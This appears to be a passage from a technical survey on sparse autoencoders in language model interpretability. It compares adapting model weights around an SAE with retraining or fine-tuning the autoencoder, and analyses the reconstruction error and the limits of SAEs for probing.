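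However, two models can give similar outputs for different reasons. Suppose an SAE's reconstruction drops the information that a text is in French but keeps latents for several French words. The original model's later layers use the language information directly. The adapted layers could learn to infer the language from the word latents and predict the next word just as well. A researcher tracing the adapted model would then find that it uses those latents to identify the language, which the original model does not do. Later activations could also resemble the original model's, because they would again contain the information that the text is in French. The KL objective rewards this workaround as much as a repair that preserves the original computation.

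*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, August 2026) runs stronger tests on a related method, which simplifies circuits made of attention heads (the separate units within an attention sublayer) and MLPs, without an SAE. Each round removes the least important connections between these components and trains a LoRA adapter to match the original model's outputs using only the connections that remain. The method keeps the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points and perplexity on separate text rises by no more than 5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so a higher value means worse predictions. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits had on average 8.1 times fewer connections than those from the strongest published method that doesn't change the model's weights.

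Senthil Kumar points out that matching the output distribution doesn't constrain the model's internals, so he compared one circuit from the adapted model with an independent account of how the original model works. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task and described their roles. The adapted circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them from that list. A circuit from the unadapted model with the same accuracy had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The adapted circuit therefore had far fewer heads with no known role, but it also lacked nine of the published heads. Three of those nine are backups that mainly matter when other heads fail.

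Senthil Kumar also changed the information carried by one group of heads and checked whether the answer changed as the published account predicts. It did 93% of the time in the adapted circuit, 74% in the unadapted circuit and 65% in the full original model. He cautions that circuit size may affect this comparison. The result is good for readability but less clearly good for faithfulness, because the adapted circuit fits the published account better than the original model does. Training may have made the computation simpler than it was in the original model.

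In a separate test, Senthil Kumar checked whether a circuit could predict the original model's mistakes. An adapter that had only learned to do the task well would get the right answer where the original gets it wrong. He used each circuit's confidence in the correct answer to rank examples by how likely the original was to fail. He scored the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistake ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, where chance is 0.5. The adapted circuits had a median of 0.894, against 0.645 for unadapted circuits with equally many connections, and did better in 10 of 11 cases. Larger unadapted circuits reached 0.981, but needed up to 500 times as many connections. Because this is still a test of outputs, it complements the comparison with a known circuit but can't replace it.

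The adapters also had side effects that the method's limit on perplexity did not detect. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the adapted models with all connections restored had a median perplexity 9% higher than the originals, an increase in loss of about 0.09 nats. In the worst case, perplexity was about 70% higher. A check for harm therefore needs text unlike the text used to train and select the adapters.

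The same tests would work for a model adapted around an SAE. Marks and colleagues have already built circuits from SAE latents for grammatical agreement. One could build such a circuit before and after adaptation, see whether the same latents matter, and check whether the adapted circuit predicts the original model's grammatical mistakes. Senthil Kumar also closed every connection in his adapted circuits, and accuracy fell to chance, so the adapter couldn't do the task by itself. The equivalent test with an SAE would be to zero the latents thought to produce a behavior and check that the adapted model can no longer produce it.

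## How adapting the model compares with retraining the autoencoder, and what this says about the error

Retraining the SAE can also shrink the loss gap, and it leaves the model that researchers want to explain unchanged. The case for adapting the model therefore depends on how the two approaches compare in compute and results. The comparison also gives clues about the error, because some very small changes to either the SAE or the model close much of the gap.

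### Training the autoencoder on the model's predictions

The usual training loss for an SAE, squared distance, treats an error in a direction the model ignores as seriously as an equal error in a direction it relies on. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the model's predictions instead. They froze the language model, ran it on the reconstructions, and adjusted the SAE to minimize

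KL(ŷ, y) + a sparsity penalty

Chen and colleagues later used the same KL term to train their adapters.

On GPT-2 small, the end-to-end SAEs added less than 45% as much loss as standard SAEs with the same L0. At layer 6, a standard SAE needed about 69 active latents per token to keep the added loss near 0.145 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed about 28.

Standard SAEs seem to use many latents to represent variation that hardly affects the model's predictions. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a cluster of 593 latents from a standard SAE, all pointing away from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cluster contained only two latents from an SAE trained partly on the model's output. Replacing each activation's component in that direction of greatest variation with one from unrelated text, at every position but the first, changed the predictions by a KL divergence of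 only 0.01.

However, end-to-end training moved the model's later activations much further from their original values than standard SAEs did, so the model may have reached similar predictions by a different computation. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a variant that also penalizes squared error at every later layer. It kept most of the improvement in loss, learned similar latents with different seeds, and left the later activations about as close to the originals as a standard SAE did. Both end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as a standard SAE. Adapting the model, by contrast, brings later activations slightly closer to the originals on average.

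### Training times

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta. They trained standard and end-to-end SAEs, all with k = 64, on 2 billion tokens for Gemma and 4 billion for Llama. At each tenth of the standard SAE's training, they fitted rank-64 adapters to all layers of the model and measured the loss. The table shows how many hours each approach took to reach a given loss:

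| Model | Loss with the SAE inserted | Standard SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 | 37 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.59 | 12 | 79 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.58 | 12 | 148 | 12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 | 243 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 | 96 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.72 | 12 | 113 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.71 | 19 | 135 | 7.1 |
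| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 | 156 | 2.2 |

On Gemma, the adapted model took 12 hours to reach each of the four losses, seemingly because it had already reached 2.57 at the first measurement. It later reached 2.55, which the end-to-end SAE never did. On Llama, the adapted model's advantage shrank as the target loss got lower, and then reversed. End-to-end training was better for getting the lowest possible loss on Llama, since it eventually reached 2.67, while the adapted model got no lower than about 2.70. The headline speedup of 20 therefore comes from the most favorable row.

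The end-to-end SAEs might also have done better with longer training and tuned learning rates. They seemed not to have converged after more than a week of training, and Chen and colleagues used learning rates that Gao and colleagues had suggested, without tuning them for end-to-end training.

Chen and colleagues also report that adaptation needed 130 times fewer backward passes through Gemma and 40 times fewer through Llama. A backward pass carries gradients back through the model. These figures are ratios of token counts. Adapting Gemma took 15 million tokens and training its end-to-end SAE took 2 billion, a ratio of 133. For Llama, the counts were 100 million and 4 billion, a ratio of 40. The ratios overstate the reduction in computation, because training adapters in every layer requires gradients from the whole model, whereas training an SAE at layer 12 requires them only from the layers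 after it. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so each backward pass for its end-to-end SAE covers only about half the model.

The measured hours are the best guide to the cost. They are also much firmer than the estimated 10-million-fold speedup over training from scratch.

### A short fine-tune of the autoencoder

In March 2025, Adam Karvonen found a way to get most of the benefit of end-to-end training with much less compute. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, he trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then added the KL term for only the last 25 million tokens. He rescaled this term on every batch to match the squared error in size. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss but made the reconstructions much worse.

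This short fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap. It matched or beat full end-to-end training on Gemma-2-2B when k was 40, 80 or 160, and took about half the time. It did worse when k was 20, where it had not fully converged.

Karvonen also compared fine-tuning the SAE directly with adapting the model, using the same number of tokens. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than placing adapters in all layers, and much better than placing them only in the layers after the SAE. The slight lead is not very informative, because his adapters had rank 16 and Chen and colleagues found that higher ranks reliably gave a lower loss. The larger lead matters more, since Chen and colleagues used adapters only in the later layers in their main tests.

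Fine-tuning the SAE is the better default for lowering the loss, because it performs at least as well as adapting the model at this scale and leaves the model unchanged. Adapters in later layers have the advantage of not affecting the latents, so a researcher can keep using existing descriptions of them, whereas fine-tuning the SAE can change what the latents respond to.

A lower loss again did not reliably improve the latents. On SAEBench, fine-tuning raised the scores of ReLU SAEs, an older type, in probing and RAVEL, but lowered them in spurious correlation removal (SCR). RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. TopK SAEs showed smaller and less consistent changes, with gains in SCR and TPP and losses in RAVEL and in a test of removing knowledge. Those gains are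 weak evidence of better latents, given Chanin's audit of SCR and TPP.

### Why small repairs recover so much

Several results suggest that part of the error is simple. Chen and colleagues trained adapters on one layer at a time. Adapting the layer just after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, and the benefit fell with distance from the SAE. Karvonen found that a rank-2 change to the SAE's own weights gave more than half the gain from fine-tuning all of them. Passing the unchanged SAE's output through a low-rank linear map or a very small neural network gave about 60% of that gain.

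Karvonen also reports that combining these remedies improves little on using one alone, and infers that they all correct the same error. But his detailed results cover only the linear map and the small network, each added to an SAE he had already fine-tuned. He gives no figures for fine-tuning the SAE and adapting the model together, the combination most relevant here.

The result for the linear map is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the map adds UVx̂ to the reconstruction x̂, the output is

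x̂ + UVx̂ = (I + UV)(W_dec f + b_dec)

An SAE followed by the map is equivalent to an SAE with a different decoder. Fine-tuning the decoder could already have made the same change, so the map should add little afterwards, whatever the cause of the error. The decoder can't absorb the small network in this way, so the network's failure to help is better evidence of a shared cause.

The same algebra suggests that the simple part of the error comes from how the SAE spreads its error across directions. Training on squared distance leaves the decoder close to the best linear reconstruction from the latents, so a linear map added after it can't bring reconstructions much closer to the original activations on average. The map can lower the loss only by making errors smaller in directions that affect the predictions and larger elsewhere. This fits Braun and colleagues' view that standard SAEs learn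 the wrong priorities, and it may explain some of the extra harm that Gurnee found in SAE errors.

Chen and colleagues compared the loss on each of 15 million tokens before and after adaptation, and it rose on 37% of them. Most of the overall improvement came from many tokens whose loss fell by between about 0.01 and 1 nat. Successful adaptation would itself cause some of the increases, because an SAE's errors sometimes happen to raise the probability of the correct token, and an adapter that restores the original prediction lowers it again. Each token's KL divergence from the original model's prediction would separate these cases from real damage, but the paper reports only the change in loss.

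### Whether the latents are too weak

Feature suppression, also called shrinkage, is an obvious candidate for a simple error. It is the weakening of latents that comes from the older penalty on their total strength. Take a single latent whose proper strength is g. If training charges c for each unit of strength, the learned strength a minimizes

(g − a)² + ca

and the minimum is at a = g − c/2. With g = 1 and c = 0.4, the latent activates at 0.8.

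TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the types that Chen and colleagues used, don't have this penalty, so the minimum is at a = g.

Even so, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. This can happen even when every active latent has its proper strength. After training on squared error, the error is roughly at right angles to the reconstruction, so their squared lengths add up to that of the original. A reconstruction that misses 19% of the squared length is therefore 10% shorter than the original (√0.81 = 0.9).

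Engels and colleagues also tested shrinkage more directly by fitting a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. If the error were mostly shrinkage, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5. They also kept the SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best latents and strengths. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%.

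Short reconstructions aren't necessarily harmful either. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE at layer 6 produced reconstructions 31% as long as the originals, while a standard SAE that added about the same loss produced reconstructions 92% as long. The model rescales its activations before later layers use them, which undoes much of the shortening. Feature suppression is therefore unlikely to explain much of what adaptation recovers in these newer SAEs.

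### Information lost and information misread

An SAE can raise the loss by dropping information that later layers need, or by passing it on in a form they misread. Let L* be the loss if the later layers matched the original predictions as closely as the reconstructions allow. The gap then splits in two:

loss gap = (inserted loss − L*) + (L* − base loss)

The first term is the added loss from misreading, and the second is that from lost information. Adapters after the SAE can reduce only the first, because they don't receive the original activations. The 30% to 55% of the added loss that adapters recovered in the main tests is therefore a rough minimum for the share due to misreading. Lost information accounts for at most the other 45% to 70%, and probably less, since larger adapters reduced the loss further.

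Some of the gap probably still comes from lost information. Fine-tuning the SAE, or adapting the layers before it, can change what the reconstruction contains, and in Karvonen's comparison both did much better than adapting only the layers after it.

Engels and colleagues divided what SAEs leave out, which they call "dark matter", differently. They call the part of the error that a linear map can predict from the original activation linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. Across their SAEs, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The map uses the original activation, but the later layers receive only the reconstruction, so linear error can contain information that those layers can't recover. It therefore isn't necessarily the part that adapters repair.

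The nonlinear error is more worrying than the linear error for the long-term prospects of SAEs. At the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at the same L0, while the linear error shrank. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, but there were fewer SAEs to compare. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These results suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE would learn than the linear error does.

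The model uses both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. Adding either one back to the reconstruction lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. If this pattern holds, there is a minimum loss that wider SAEs can't get below. Adaptation might lower that minimum by training the model to work without the missing information, but the explanation would still leave out how the original model used it.

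Other SAEs may capture some of what one SAE misses. Engels and colleagues predicted 6% to 10% of the total error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. They also suggest adding a small dense channel to SAEs, which could carry some of the linear error but would also add a part of the activation that no latent explains.

### Whether the loss limits the usefulness of autoencoders

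The case for reducing the loss gap assumes that the gap makes SAEs less useful. Later studies cast doubt on this for some of the main uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents help to train probes. The team included Engels and Tegmark, two of the three researchers behind the adaptation method. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, and simulated a practitioner who picks the best of five standard kinds of probe on validation data. They then checked whether adding probes built on SAE latents to the options improved the practitioner's results on test data.

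The SAE probes did not help. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They also did not improve average performance when data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. Compared directly with an ordinary probe, they did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

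Misreading by the later layers can't explain this failure, because a probe uses the latents directly without running those layers. Lost information might explain some of it, since SAEs with a higher L0, which keep more of the activation, made better probes. In an accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team concluded that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks researchers care about. The probing results of Chen and colleagues are similarly modest. Adapting all layers raised accuracy from 73.2% to 76.0% when the probe used a single latent, but made almost no difference with two or more.

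Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. They decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", but did not abandon SAEs entirely. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, two of the co-authors, also worked on the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs released later that year.

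The most careful defense of SAEs is in the October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which covers 138 studies. They agree that someone who already knows what to detect should start with an ordinary probe, and that someone who wants to steer a model should first try adding a direction taken straight from its activations. On one benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, this simpler steering method scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3, although the two edited different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, or want to reuse one set of latents for many questions.

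Probing and detection are therefore poor tests of whether a smaller loss gap is useful. A supervised probe is trained on the correct labels, an advantage it would keep even if the SAE reconstructed activations perfectly. Circuit analysis depends much more directly on the gap because its error nodes are unexplained. Karvonen, like Chen and colleagues, expects a lower loss to help circuit analysis most, but he did not test this either.
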